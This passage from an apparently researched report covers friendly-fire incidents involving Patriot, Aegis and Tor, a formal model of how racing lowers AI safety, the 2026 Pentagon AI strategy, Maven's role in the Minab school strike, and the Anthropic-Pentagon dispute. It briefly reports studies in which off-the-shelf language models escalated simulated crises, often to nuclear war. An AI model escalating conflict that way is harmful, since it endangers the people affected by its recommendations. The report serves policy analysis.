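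Hawley found that a series of operational tests had also shown that Patriot sometimes confused one kind of target with another. Software upgrades did not fully solve the problem, and crews did not learn of it in training. Developers had assumed that operators would compensate for the software's errors, and nobody tested that assumption. Human-factors specialists, Hawley's own profession, had often let others dismiss such problems as training matters for someone to fix later. He found that most problems labelled this way never received attention.

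The Air Force, which controlled air operations, first responded by barring Patriot batteries from engaging anything without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively removed Patriot from combat, since there is often no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. Patriot made no more launches in the war, but Iraq also fired no more ballistic missiles at it, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. The Air Force still held the authority to approve engagements in 2017.

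The Army then changed the equipment and the chain of command. Battalions tried a fire coordination centre, where a larger team could make decisions that two people in a van had previously made. In *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011), Hawley describes a new setting called Weapon Safe, which requires operators to consent explicitly before Patriot engages a target. It gives commanders the second look they had wanted in 2003 without the trap that led to the loss of the F/A-18.

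The first large test of the new software was discouraging. In the preceding months, the unit had completed its scheduled training without reaching the required standard. During the test, crews shot down simulated friendly aircraft too often, under conditions similar to those of 2003. Test staff rewrote events to suit what the crews could do, which made the results less informative. Hawley's team still faced heavy pressure to support a conditional release, on the promise that somebody would fix the problems afterwards.

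A gap in the rules made that promise hard to enforce. A manager whose equipment performs poorly in a test must produce a plan to fix it, and an independent evaluator tracks the work. The evaluator judged that he could not require the same of the commands responsible for training. He could tell them about a weakness, but they did not have to respond.

Training improved somewhat. Crews now practise on incidents like those of 2003 and learn to question Patriot's identifications. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that courses were not much longer, that soldiers moved on before they became expert, and that similar errors still occurred in tests, especially when events departed from the script. He had warned the Army early and had an obvious interest in showing he was right, but the British board and the Defense Science Board supported much of his diagnosis. J. Michael Gilmore, then head of the Pentagon's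 independent testing office, also concluded after a later test that operating Patriot required more expertise than Army training provided.

Britain's changes were narrower and easier to check. The head of Strike Command, the Royal Air Force's combat arm, recommended that crews check their IFF with a controller after every take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warning be modified to respond to every kind of IFF failure. The Ministry of Defence said in May 2004 that this work was under way. Either measure might have alerted the crew to their IFF fault, and procedures already existed for flying home without IFF.

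### Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired ballistic missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran with a Russian-built Tor short-range missile system was waiting for retaliation. It fired two missiles at a Ukrainian Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran's main airport, killing all 176 people on board.

Iran denied responsibility for three days and then admitted it. Its civil aviation investigators reported that the crew had moved the launcher without properly realigning it to north, leaving its bearings wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared on the operator's display to be approaching Tehran. The operator could not reach his command centre, which might have corrected him, and fired without the permission his orders required. The investigators did not blame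 automation.

Canada, which had lost many citizens and residents, appointed its own forensic team. The team found no evidence that Iran had planned the shootdown, but held Iran's civil and military authorities responsible and criticised them for leaving the airspace open that night. It also thought Iran's report left important questions unanswered. In 2023, an Iranian court sentenced ten members of the armed forces to prison, giving the unit's commander the longest term. Many of the victims' families rejected the trial, saying it protected senior officials.

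Iran has published too little about its air-defence procedures for outsiders to judge whether they improved. The clearest international response was a Canadian initiative to help governments and airlines share warnings about conflict zones. Such warnings can keep airliners away from frightened missile crews even if the crews get no better at identifying them, but governments must be willing to close their airspace while they are fighting.

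### USS Gettysburg

Around 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024, the USS *Gettysburg* fired at two American F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The *Gettysburg*, a cruiser of the same class as the *Vincennes*, was protecting the carrier from Houthi missiles and drones. The first jet's crew survived by ejecting before the missile hit. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind its target. According to Air Force Times, the cruiser's crew had also targeted a third F/A-18 but did not fire.

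The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The cruiser's IFF had failed repeatedly, and its connection to Link 16, a radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had deteriorated for weeks. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the sailors on watch did not know IFF was not working and thought all the friendly aircraft had landed. The team had labelled the returning jets "unknown" rather than "friendly", then mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

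Other safeguards were also weak that night. The crew had reduced the ship's radar coverage so a helicopter could land, and a radar aircraft overhead was having equipment trouble. The *Gettysburg* had operated with the carrier's group on only seven of the previous 45 days and had missed the planning for that day's strikes. After a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", almost five minutes passed without a cease-fire order from the officer in charge of the group's watch.

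As in 2003, the crew of the *Gettysburg* lacked a working IFF reply and a full picture of the airspace, and they mistook a friendly aircraft for an incoming missile. But this time the captain decided to fire, so having a person make the decision did not prevent the mistake. Although he had the authority to hold fire, he had lost track of what was happening around the ship, and his team could not help him work it out.

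Investigators judged that his decision was wrong given everything available to him, and that it was neither responsible nor prudent. They said he could have understood and reduced the technical and training problems, but they also said people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. The Navy replaced him in January 2025 and has not published any punishments. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, admitted he had failed to assess how much risk had built up in the group.

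After the shootdown, the Navy spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis software and began 15 training initiatives. Officials said that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers, and that the repairs were still in progress. These are substantial steps, but the Navy has published no test results showing whether crews now make fewer mistakes.

### Why did a known kind of fault last two decades?

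The equipment had changed. Members of the Defense Science Board heard a briefing in 2004 on Mode 5, a newer form of military IFF, and the *Gettysburg*'s crew were using it 20 years later. One of their problems was that Mode 5 information did not always appear on the ship's displays. Better radio equipment could not prevent a fault that occurred later, between an aircraft's reply and an operator's decision.

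Several organisations share responsibility for that path. One handles the aircraft's transmitter, another the radar and its software, and others the codes, the data links and crew training. Each can meet its own requirements while the path as a whole fails. The Defense Science Board wrote that it "remains puzzled" that poor IFF had never attracted enough support for a proper fix. Divided responsibility is probably part of the reason.

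IFF faults probably also go unrepaired because disasters are rare. Most IFF failures do no harm, because a controller recognises the aircraft or nobody is shooting at the time. An exercise in which IFF works badly ends with a report and no casualties, and a repair that nobody is clearly responsible for must compete with new missiles for money. The *Gettysburg*'s IFF had failed several times, but nobody had properly reported the failures up the chain of command, and the carrier group had left them largely uncorrected. People may have grown used to a fault that had not yet hurt anyone.

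Some of the knowledge is also classified, so a Navy trainer or a software contractor might never have seen the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot or the Army's findings on the two shootdowns. The Navy has tried to avoid this problem with the *Gettysburg* report. Rear Admiral Kavon Hakimzadeh, who oversaw the investigation, advised sending it to dozens of units.

### A warning from Kuwait

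On 2 March 2026, during the American war with Iran, three US F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait. All six crew members survived. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, first blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Many readers would have taken that phrase to mean a missile battery.

A day later, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reported that people familiar with the case suspected at least one Kuwaiti fighter pilot, and that surface-to-air fire was no longer the leading theory. Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a single F/A-18 had fired three missiles. The Journal relied on three sources, and Reuters could not confirm the story, according to zougla.gr's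 *Μαχητικό αεροσκάφος του Κουβέιτ κατέρριψε κατά λάθος τα τρία F-15 των ΗΠΑ*.

No official finding on who fired, or why, appears to have been published by early December 2026. *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service listed the three jets as losses to friendly fire, but that does not settle the cause. Treating the case as a failure of automation would be premature. If the newspaper reports are right, a trained pilot made the same mistake three times in one morning, under procedures that called for an IFF query and then a look at the other aircraft.

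The relevant comparison is therefore between an automated system and the people who would otherwise do its job. One incident cannot show which makes more mistakes, but it does show that removing the software would not end fratricide, the military term for mistaken attacks on one's own side.

### Which responses worked?

| Response | Where leaders tried it | What is known of its effect |
|---|---|---|
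| More operator control | Patriot's Weapon Safe setting | Prevents unintended launches, but does not correct a wrong display |
| Retraining | The Navy after 1988 and 2024, the Army after 2003 | Better results in Navy laboratories, but Patriot crews repeated old errors in tests |
| Software repair | Patriot and Aegis | Similar errors in Patriot's next large test, and no public results yet for Aegis |
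| Punishment | Prison terms in Iran, undisclosed measures in the US Navy | Unknown |
| Withdrawal of firing authority | Patriot in 2003 | No more shootdowns, but no more missiles to stop |

In almost all of these cases a person chose to fire, which limits what the most popular remedy, more operator control, can achieve. The exception was the F/A-18 in 2003, and Weapon Safe directly addresses that kind of accident. In the other cases, the crew needed information that did not depend on the same faulty display, such as a second radar's view or a call to a controller, and enough time to use it. A warning when IFF or a data link stops working would also help, because a crew that knows its picture is incomplete has a reason to hesitate.

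Punishment is harder to assess. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, saying he could have stopped the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the board knew how events had ended and the officer had done what the Army trained him to do. But airmen from the *Truman* were upset that nobody seemed to be held accountable or to be preventing a repeat. It is reasonable to blame senior officers for tolerating faults they knew about, but that differs from blaming a crew for trusting equipment they had been told to trust.

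None of these armed forces abandoned the system involved. The US Navy kept building Aegis ships after 1988, the US Army kept Patriot, and Iran kept the Tor. Keeping Patriot, at least, was easy to defend. The system had killed three allied airmen, but the missiles it engaged had caused no deaths or damage, and the Army had no other system that could do the job. A force with a workable alternative would have had a stronger reason to stop.

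### Who investigates whom?

In most cases, the service that fired also led the investigation. An American admiral investigated the *Vincennes* shootdown, and the International Civil Aviation Organization, a United Nations agency, also conducted a separate inquiry. The commander of another carrier group oversaw the *Gettysburg* investigation. Insiders understand the equipment and have access to classified recordings, but their promotions may depend on the people they would have to criticise.

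The Tornado inquiry shows the value of an investigator from outside that chain. The Royal Air Force had lost two men to another country's weapon, so it had reason to look closely at both the weapon and its own aircraft. The US Army shared evidence, including American witness statements, and a British defence minister reported the conclusions to Parliament (Caplin, 2004). This produced a clear public account of faults on both sides. But the board could not order the Americans to change anything, only recommend that British liaison officers follow up on what the United States did.

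A military may also investigate itself after the opposite error, when its defences miss a real attack. The day before the F-15Es went down, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at a port in Kuwait. The Straits Times' *Army made 'every effort' to prevent deaths from Iranian drone in Kuwait* (2026) reports that the Army's own review found radar had not detected the drone, but concluded that the Army had made every effort to protect the troops. Some soldiers said commanders had ignored warnings about the site, and families have asked for an outside investigation.

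## Does competition make militaries field systems they distrust?

The US Army kept Patriot after 2003 because nothing else it owned could do the same job. A force may also field a system it distrusts because it fears a rival will field one first. Many writers on military AI expect that fear to lower standards, leading a force to accept a less reliable system than it would if it had no rival.

Even if rivalry raises military spending on AI, it may not make forces field systems they distrust. A force could spend heavily and put much of the money into testing, or spend little and skip the tests. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS argues in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that military AI did not then meet the usual definition of an arms race. The definition he uses requires military budgets to grow by more than 10% a year, compared with a historical average of 4 to 5%. One estimate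 put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7% of the Pentagon's budget. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI's share at roughly 1% and described the United States and China as competing to adopt the technology. He still thinks this competition could lower safety standards.

A historical case supports the stronger claim only if officials had reason to doubt a system, fielded it anyway, and did so because of a rival. Budget deadlines, casualties in a current war and overconfidence can also lead officials to cut testing short.

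### How a race can lower safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows mathematically how rivalry could have this effect. It models teams racing to build the first powerful AI, but notes that the model also fits other technology races in which finishing first brings a large advantage.

Each team has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

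A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would win one time in n anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when:

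s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least as large as en, no team gains by cutting safety, so every team chooses complete safety. A team with no rivals would also choose complete safety, because it has nobody to beat. The difference between 1 and s is therefore the safety lost to competition, which is the effect the claim describes.

### Two forces and one changed number

In a hypothetical race, two forces compete to field an autonomous air-defence network. Each force's capability is between 0 and 1, but neither knows where it stands on that scale. Each considers the other's success as bad as a disaster.

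If both forces test fully, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5. If one cuts its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning rises to 59.5%. Its network then works nine times in ten, so its expected payoff rises to about 0.54. The other force can reason the same way. Once both are at 0.9, each has a payoff of only 0.45, less than the 0.5 they started with, but either can still gain by cutting further. They stop at 0.5, where the winner's network is as likely to cause a disaster as to work. A force that cut further, to 0.4, would lower its own payoff from 0.25 to 0.238.

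If the enmity is halved, each force values the other's success at 0.5. When both test fully, each gets a payoff of 0.75. A force that cut its safety to 0.9 would get only about 0.74, so neither force does.

Both forces would also test fully, even at the highest enmity, if a given cut in safety improved a force's score by only half as much. Much of the argument about military AI is about how much advantage an under-tested weapon gives.

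The safe result also depends on the two forces knowing little. The table shows what Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give for the same forces when they know more.

| What each force knows | Chance of disaster, enmity 1 | Chance of disaster, enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A force that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks. In a model where both sides' capabilities are public, the stronger force always wins, but it cuts its safety just enough to discourage the weaker one from competing. When enmity is at its highest, a leader with a lead of 0.5 chooses a safety level of 0.5, and a leader with a lead of 0.1 chooses 0.1. Good intelligence can therefore make a leader more careful when its rival is far behind, but it makes the leader reckless when the rival is close.

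The model leaves out much of what matters in war. It assumes one race with one winner, in which an unsafe system is as useful as a safe one until it causes a disaster that hurts both sides equally. In war, an unreliable weapon often hurts its owner first. An essay in TIME adds that real AI races depend on how much slowing down improves safety and how bad it is to come second. The model shows that the claim is coherent, but whether any armed force behaves this way has to be checked against the historical record.

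### Officials who put speed first

American officials have endorsed part of the trade-off in writing. The Department of War (2026) issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* on 9 January. In it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called military AI a race, then told the armed forces to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", a term he did not define.

Other orders in the memorandum put the sentence into practice. Suppliers must be able to deliver their newest models to the armed forces within 30 days of public release. A board that meets monthly can waive requirements that are not in law, and military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI face a funding review. Hegseth ordered officials to measure deployment speed, usage and effect on missions, but the public text does not require them to measure failure rates.

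He probably considers testing an obstacle to rapid experimentation and fielding. He calls for removing "blockers" to a list of activities that includes test and evaluation, which could mean clearing obstacles to testing, but the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding".

This is direct evidence that fear of a rival has lowered the standard officials intend to apply. The Navy adopted the same trade-off in its own strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*. Neither document shows that anyone has fielded a particular system despite doubting it. Hegseth's orders cover both software for "kill chain execution" and office assistants, whose mistakes matter far less.

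The Pentagon also cited rivals when it revised its targeting doctrine in April. According to a Bloomberg report that NDTV published, military planners wrote that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' advances in AI "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". They also warned against over-reliance on AI without human oversight and called for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the doctrine does not supply. "May require" is a forecast and does not lower any standard yet, but future officials could use it to justify lowering one on the basis of a rival's actions rather than how well the system works.

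### Two kinds of speed

Scharre distinguishes the speed of fighting from the speed of fielding systems. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States should respond if a rival's machines could make decisions faster than people, "even if they're bad." If both sides hand over more decisions to machines to keep up, neither gains a lasting advantage and both lose control. Similarly, when automated trading caused sudden crashes in financial markets, regulators made exchanges pause trading if prices moved too fast, but no regulator can impose a pause on two countries at war. A March commentary from CNAS (2026) argues that as adversaries use more autonomy, people will have to trust AI that they can't effectively supervise.

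How fast militaries field AI matters more for the claim about standards. Scharre fears a "race to the bottom" in which armed forces deploy AI before they have finished testing it. In a 2019 essay that CNAS (2019) excerpts, he argued that the perception of a race endangered each country more than falling behind did. In the model's terms, a leader that is 0.5 ahead but believes it is only 0.1 ahead would needlessly cut its safety level from 0.5 to 0.1.

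Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, instead considers moving too slowly the larger risk. He, Lauren Kahn and Laura Resnik Samotin wrote this in a *Foreign Affairs* article excerpted by the Atlantic Council, but they also wrote that hasty work could produce deadly accidents and that AI must be safe to be effective. Hegseth ranks the risks in the same order, but that ranking does not determine how much to test. Even if slowness is the larger danger overall, a particular two-week test may prevent more harm than the delay causes.

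The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) also combines concern about rivals such as China with a call for more evidence before fielding. It warns that extreme scepticism could give an advantage to less scrupulous competitors. It also objects to studies in which off-the-shelf language models escalated simulated crises, often to nuclear war. In a study by the same writers, a simple instruction to be cautious reduced this behaviour significantly. But the paper still recommends that the Pentagon have its own independent evaluators and phase in deployments.

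### Do officers support systems they distrust?

*US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) offers some direct evidence from a survey. In October 2023, Lushenko asked officers at two American war colleges to rate, from one to five, their trust in an AI-enabled weapon and their support for it. He varied whether the AI made battlefield or strategic decisions and whether a person or a machine oversaw it.

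Officers supported battlefield AI under machine oversight significantly more than they trusted it. Lushenko suggests they expect it to shorten the time between finding and attacking a target, which senior leaders consider vital against a major rival. Officers trusted machine-supervised AI least for strategic decisions, where their trust was 18.8% lower than that of a comparison group whose scenario didn't specify the type of oversight or decision.

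Officers in the survey who thought that other countries' adoption of AI forced the United States to follow tended to trust the technology more, so fear of a rival did not simply make officers accept weapons they distrusted. Perhaps worry about a rival makes people optimistic about the system meant to counter it, or perhaps enthusiasts are more likely to believe that the United States must keep up. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations, and its respondents were not a representative sample. They were also judging a hypothetical weapon, and an officer who has to take a real one into combat may demand more of it.

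### Why commanders turn systems down

The people who use an unreliable weapon are often the first to suffer from it, so they have a reason to refuse it. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) gives several examples. During the fighting with Yemen's Houthi forces in 2024, the captain of a US warship postponed an AI-based software update because of uncertainty about using it in combat. Army helicopter units left their Shadow surveillance drones at home because more reliable aircraft were already available overseas.

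Testing can also hold a system back for years. In 2012, the Navy ordered an unmanned helicopter, the MQ-8C Fire Scout, to meet an urgent need. It flew within about a year, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. Accidents grounded the fleet for months in 2020, and in 2024 the Navy decided to give it up. Commanders can restrict a system much faster in a war. In 2003, the Air Force, which controlled air operations, barred the Army's Patriot batteries from firing without its permission.

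Ukraine is a harder test of the claim because it is fighting for survival and can buy an AI guidance module for about $300 a drone. It still has not adopted fully autonomous drones at scale. Steckler attributes this to people still outperforming the available systems. Ukraine trained more than 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. A Ukrainian soldier told him that when equipment fails, "we simply stop using it."

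Rushing development can also fail to produce a lead. The Pentagon's Replicator programme promised several thousand autonomous systems within two years but had delivered only hundreds by its August 2025 deadline. Most were Switchblade attack drones, which had performed poorly in Ukraine because their early testing had not prepared them for heavy jamming. Lockheed, which makes the THAAD missile defence system, blamed the system's years of failed tests on rushed development and poor quality control. The Army fielded THAAD in 2008, 16 years after the contract. The model predicts that even bitter enemies will test fully when rushing gains them so little, provided that both sides know this.

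Bureaucracy slows adoption further. Kreps (2025) notes in *AI on the Frontline* that during the Cold War, long testing cycles and disputes between the services kept laser-guided bombs in limited roles for years after they were technically ready. In *The Case for Caution*, Morgan Plummer (2025) thinks this slowness may be protecting the Pentagon from its own enthusiasm. In one test, marines approached an autonomous system's sensors undetected by hiding in a cardboard box. Plummer wants independent teams to try to break any AI system before it is used in an attack.

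This restraint has limits. The same government took decades to put better safety devices into its nuclear weapons, so slowness is not always a sign of care. Users can reject a system only for faults they know about, and in 2003 Patriot's crews had learned to trust theirs. Users also need an alternative. The helicopter units had other aircraft, but a Patriot crew facing a ballistic missile had no other way to stop it.

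The people who buy equipment may not learn that soldiers in the field refuse to use it. The Army kept pairing Shadow drones with helicopters until 2025, and in 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its best aviation battalion, partly for persisting with the pairing. Junior leaders had no good way to report that the pairing did not work. Steckler expects a major war to remove most of the barriers that now slow adoption, so peacetime caution is weak evidence of what commanders would accept in such a war.

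### Which cases show rivalry at work?

The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane, is Scharre's main example of rushed testing. Four crashes during its development killed 30 American service members. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which then caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The programme manager said that meeting a funding deadline had mattered more than completing the tests. The United States had no military equal at the time, so a military can cut testing severely even without a close rival.

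Plummer's examples mostly show optimism about new technology. In the 1950s, the US Army reorganised its divisions into five "battle groups" each because it expected to fight with small nuclear weapons. The weapons proved politically unusable, and the new units were too small for long battles. In the early 2000s, the Army began redesigning itself around Future Combat Systems, a family of automated and unmanned vehicles. The technology never matured, and the programme cost tens of billions of dollars before it was cancelled. Competition with the Soviet Union helps explain the first change but not the second. In both, leaders believed too much in the technology rather than knowingly accepting a poor system.

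| Case | What the force did | Main pressure | Did rivalry lower the standard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 14 torpedo | Skipped live tests | Cost | No |
| Nuclear weapons, late 1950s | Sealed in the nuclear material so that weapons were ready at once | Fear of a surprise attack | Yes |
| M-16 rifle in Vietnam | Rushed it to troops, and it often failed | Current war | Unclear |
| V-22 Osprey | Ran a third of the planned tests of one hazard | Funding deadline | No |
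| Future Combat Systems | Redesigned units around immature technology | Optimism | Little sign of it |
| Ukrainian drones | Cut approval from one or two years to as little as two weeks | An invading enemy | Yes, for cheap weapons that troops can discard |
| 2026 AI strategy | Ranked slowness above imperfect alignment | Fear of falling behind | Yes in policy, with no failure data yet |

The nuclear case fits the claim best. The services gave up the protection of removable capsules because they feared a Soviet attack. But rivalry did not prevent every safety improvement. The Air Force stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on alert the day after the Thule crash, at the height of the Cold War.

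Ukraine's two-week approvals also show that pressure from an enemy can reduce the evidence a force requires before fielding a system. Accepting less evidence makes sense for drones that cost little and usually harm nobody when they fail. The approvals are a much weaker guide to whether a government would accept the same evidence for a system that chooses targets across a whole region.

Most of the other cases would probably have happened without a rival. It is hard to be certain, because the United States has had a rival for most of the period since 1945, which leaves few years for comparison. Rivalry may also work indirectly, by creating the budgets and deadlines that officials then blame. The record suggests that rivalry can lower standards, mainly when leaders expect readiness to decide the outcome, but that armed forces cut testing for ordinary reasons at least as often.

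### What is known about China and Russia

The claim applies to every side in a race, but nearly all the detailed evidence is American or Ukrainian. Scharre notes that Soviet and Russian submarines have had many more accidents than American ones. That could reflect lower standards under competitive pressure, or less money and poorer maintenance. An essay excerpted by CNAS (2023) argues that Beijing's desire for rapid progress has invited disaster before. That would support the claim only if Beijing was hurrying because of a foreign rival rather than for domestic reasons.

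China is reportedly training soldiers to corrupt an enemy's data and exploit weaknesses in its algorithms, according to Steckler. Chinese commanders therefore seem to expect their opponents' AI to be brittle, but this does not show how reliable they require their own to be. Public claims of success for Russia's Lancet drone do not include the tests it passed before use.

This gap makes the American argument for speed hard to check. Officials who can't see a rival's test results may assume that the rival has few scruples and is close behind. If it is testing carefully, or has had the same trouble with unreliable software, they are giving up safety to beat an opponent that is moving more slowly than they think.

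### Who pays when a system fails?

Commanders have reason to be cautious when failures injure their own troops. But in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology*, Scott Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, argues that armed forces adopt AI faster than most civilian institutions because competition rewards early use, secrecy hides mistakes, and failures often harm people outside the military. Taxpayers fund failed programmes, and civilians may die when software or an analyst picks the wrong target.

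Israel's use of AI tools in Gaza helped raise the number of targets identified from about 50 a year to 100 a day. Outsiders do not know how accurate the tools were. Even if every target was lawful, many more targets can mean many more legally permitted civilian deaths, because the law weighs expected civilian deaths against military advantage separately for each strike. The Ukrainian programme Test in Ukraine lets foreign companies gather data by trying new weapons at the front, where Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk.

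Sullivan and Steckler mostly describe different failures, which is why they seem to disagree about how cautious armed forces are. A pilot whose drone crashes sees the failure and may suffer the consequences, while an analyst whose software recommends the wrong building may never learn of the mistake. Armed forces are therefore more likely to reject a weapon that misses than one that hits the wrong people, and a fall in standards would be hardest to notice in target selection.

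AI developers face a similar split. Customers notice when a model writes broken code or invents a legal case, and they can switch to a competitor. Sullivan observes that companies using unreliable AI have faced lawsuits and reputational damage. These pressures work well against frequent failures that hurt the customer, but poorly against a rare disaster that hurts people who never bought the product.

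Suppose a company worth $100 billion can earn an extra $5 billion by releasing a model early, with a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $20 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $1 billion, and releasing the model early is still profitable for the company. Its staff also don't have to take the model into battle, and they can object or resign, as some employees at OpenAI and Google DeepMind did after those companies signed Pentagon contracts without the limits that Anthropic had demanded.

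Companies probably feel less enmity towards one another than countries at war do, since a rival's successful product can still benefit everyone. But the number of competitors also matters. In the model, two teams with enmity of 0.5 and no knowledge of anyone's capability choose complete safety, while five such teams choose a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60% chance of disaster. A real race would not produce that figure, but the direction of the effect means that friendlier competitors may still test less carefully when there are more of them.

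## What has happened since frontier models entered military use?

Several competing AI developers now supply the US military. By June 2024, Anthropic had put its Claude models on the government's classified networks, and says it was the first company to do so. In July 2025, Anthropic and three other American companies signed Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho.

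The models mostly do staff work. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive lists intelligence analysis and simulation among Claude's uses. Harris and Cho add operational planning and cyber operations. Richard and colleagues describe a Pentagon project, Agent Network, that goes further. Announced in June 2026, it will use AI agents to continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders.

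Frontier models can affect whom US forces attack, because officers act on the summaries and target lists the models help to prepare. The Pentagon is not publicly known to use a frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

### Maven and the Iran war

The US military uses AI in targeting mainly through the Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir. The system combines more than 150 data inputs into one picture that commanders use to plan operations and choose targets. Since 2017, Maven has relied mainly on computer vision, which finds objects such as vehicles in images. Palantir added frontier models, including Claude, only recently. Testers can score a vision program against images that people have labelled, but they have no comparable set of correct answers for scoring a frontier model's summary of fifty intelligence reports.

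Steckler cites an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery for the government, as saying that computer vision raised the number of targets staff could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000. The official said Claude raised it to 5,000 by streamlining the operators' work. These figures come from one official and don't measure accuracy.

The reported figures for Maven's processing capacity also do not measure attacks. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about 340 a day. Maven could reportedly process about 15 times that many a day. Steckler credits AI with increasing the speed and scale of the strikes, but he judges that this brought no strategic success and did not change how America fights. Claude was also reportedly used in the raid that captured Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro, but its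 role remains unclear.

Faster targeting produces more mistakes even if the error rate stays the same. If one target record in 1,000 wrongly described a civilian site as military, and no later check caught it, 13,000 strikes would hit 13 such sites.

### The Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon has said little officially except that it is investigating, and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility by late September. That month, United Nations investigators found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime and said the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". Their report is not binding, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes.

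In July, members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings on the school strike in Minab, Iran, according to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's advisers would withhold the findings until after the 3 November elections. The Pentagon does not appear to have released them by early December.

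*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gives the fullest account, drawing on unnamed officials involved in the investigation. The school stood on land that was once part of a military compound. Satellite images show that it had been walled off by 2017, and a later image shows play markings on the ground. One analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven therefore received the site labeled as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

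Several later checks were weak. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left less time to finalize the targets. Maven cut much of the work of listing targets from hours to several minutes. Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian protection teams, leaving one person out of ten at US Central Command, and nobody from those teams reviewed the school. The officials could not say whether such a review would have caught the error.

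They also said that some Central Command staff relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cautions that the reporting does not establish that AI decided on its own to attack the school. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, says people kept final authority over targets.

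No official finding appears to identify which of Maven's AI components, if any, handled the school's record, so the public evidence does not support blaming Claude or any other frontier model. The same outdated record could have led to the same strike without AI. If the officials are right, some staff assumed that the software would compensate for errors in the data, but no such safeguard existed. Patriot's developers had made the reverse assumption, that operators would compensate for errors in the software.

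Palantir has since added functions to Maven that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. That is useful, but users also need to know how many errors the functions miss, or they may trust the new check as uncritically as some trusted the imaginary one.

### The dispute over Claude

By the time of the strike, the Pentagon and Anthropic were in dispute over the terms of Claude's use. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Anthropic wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

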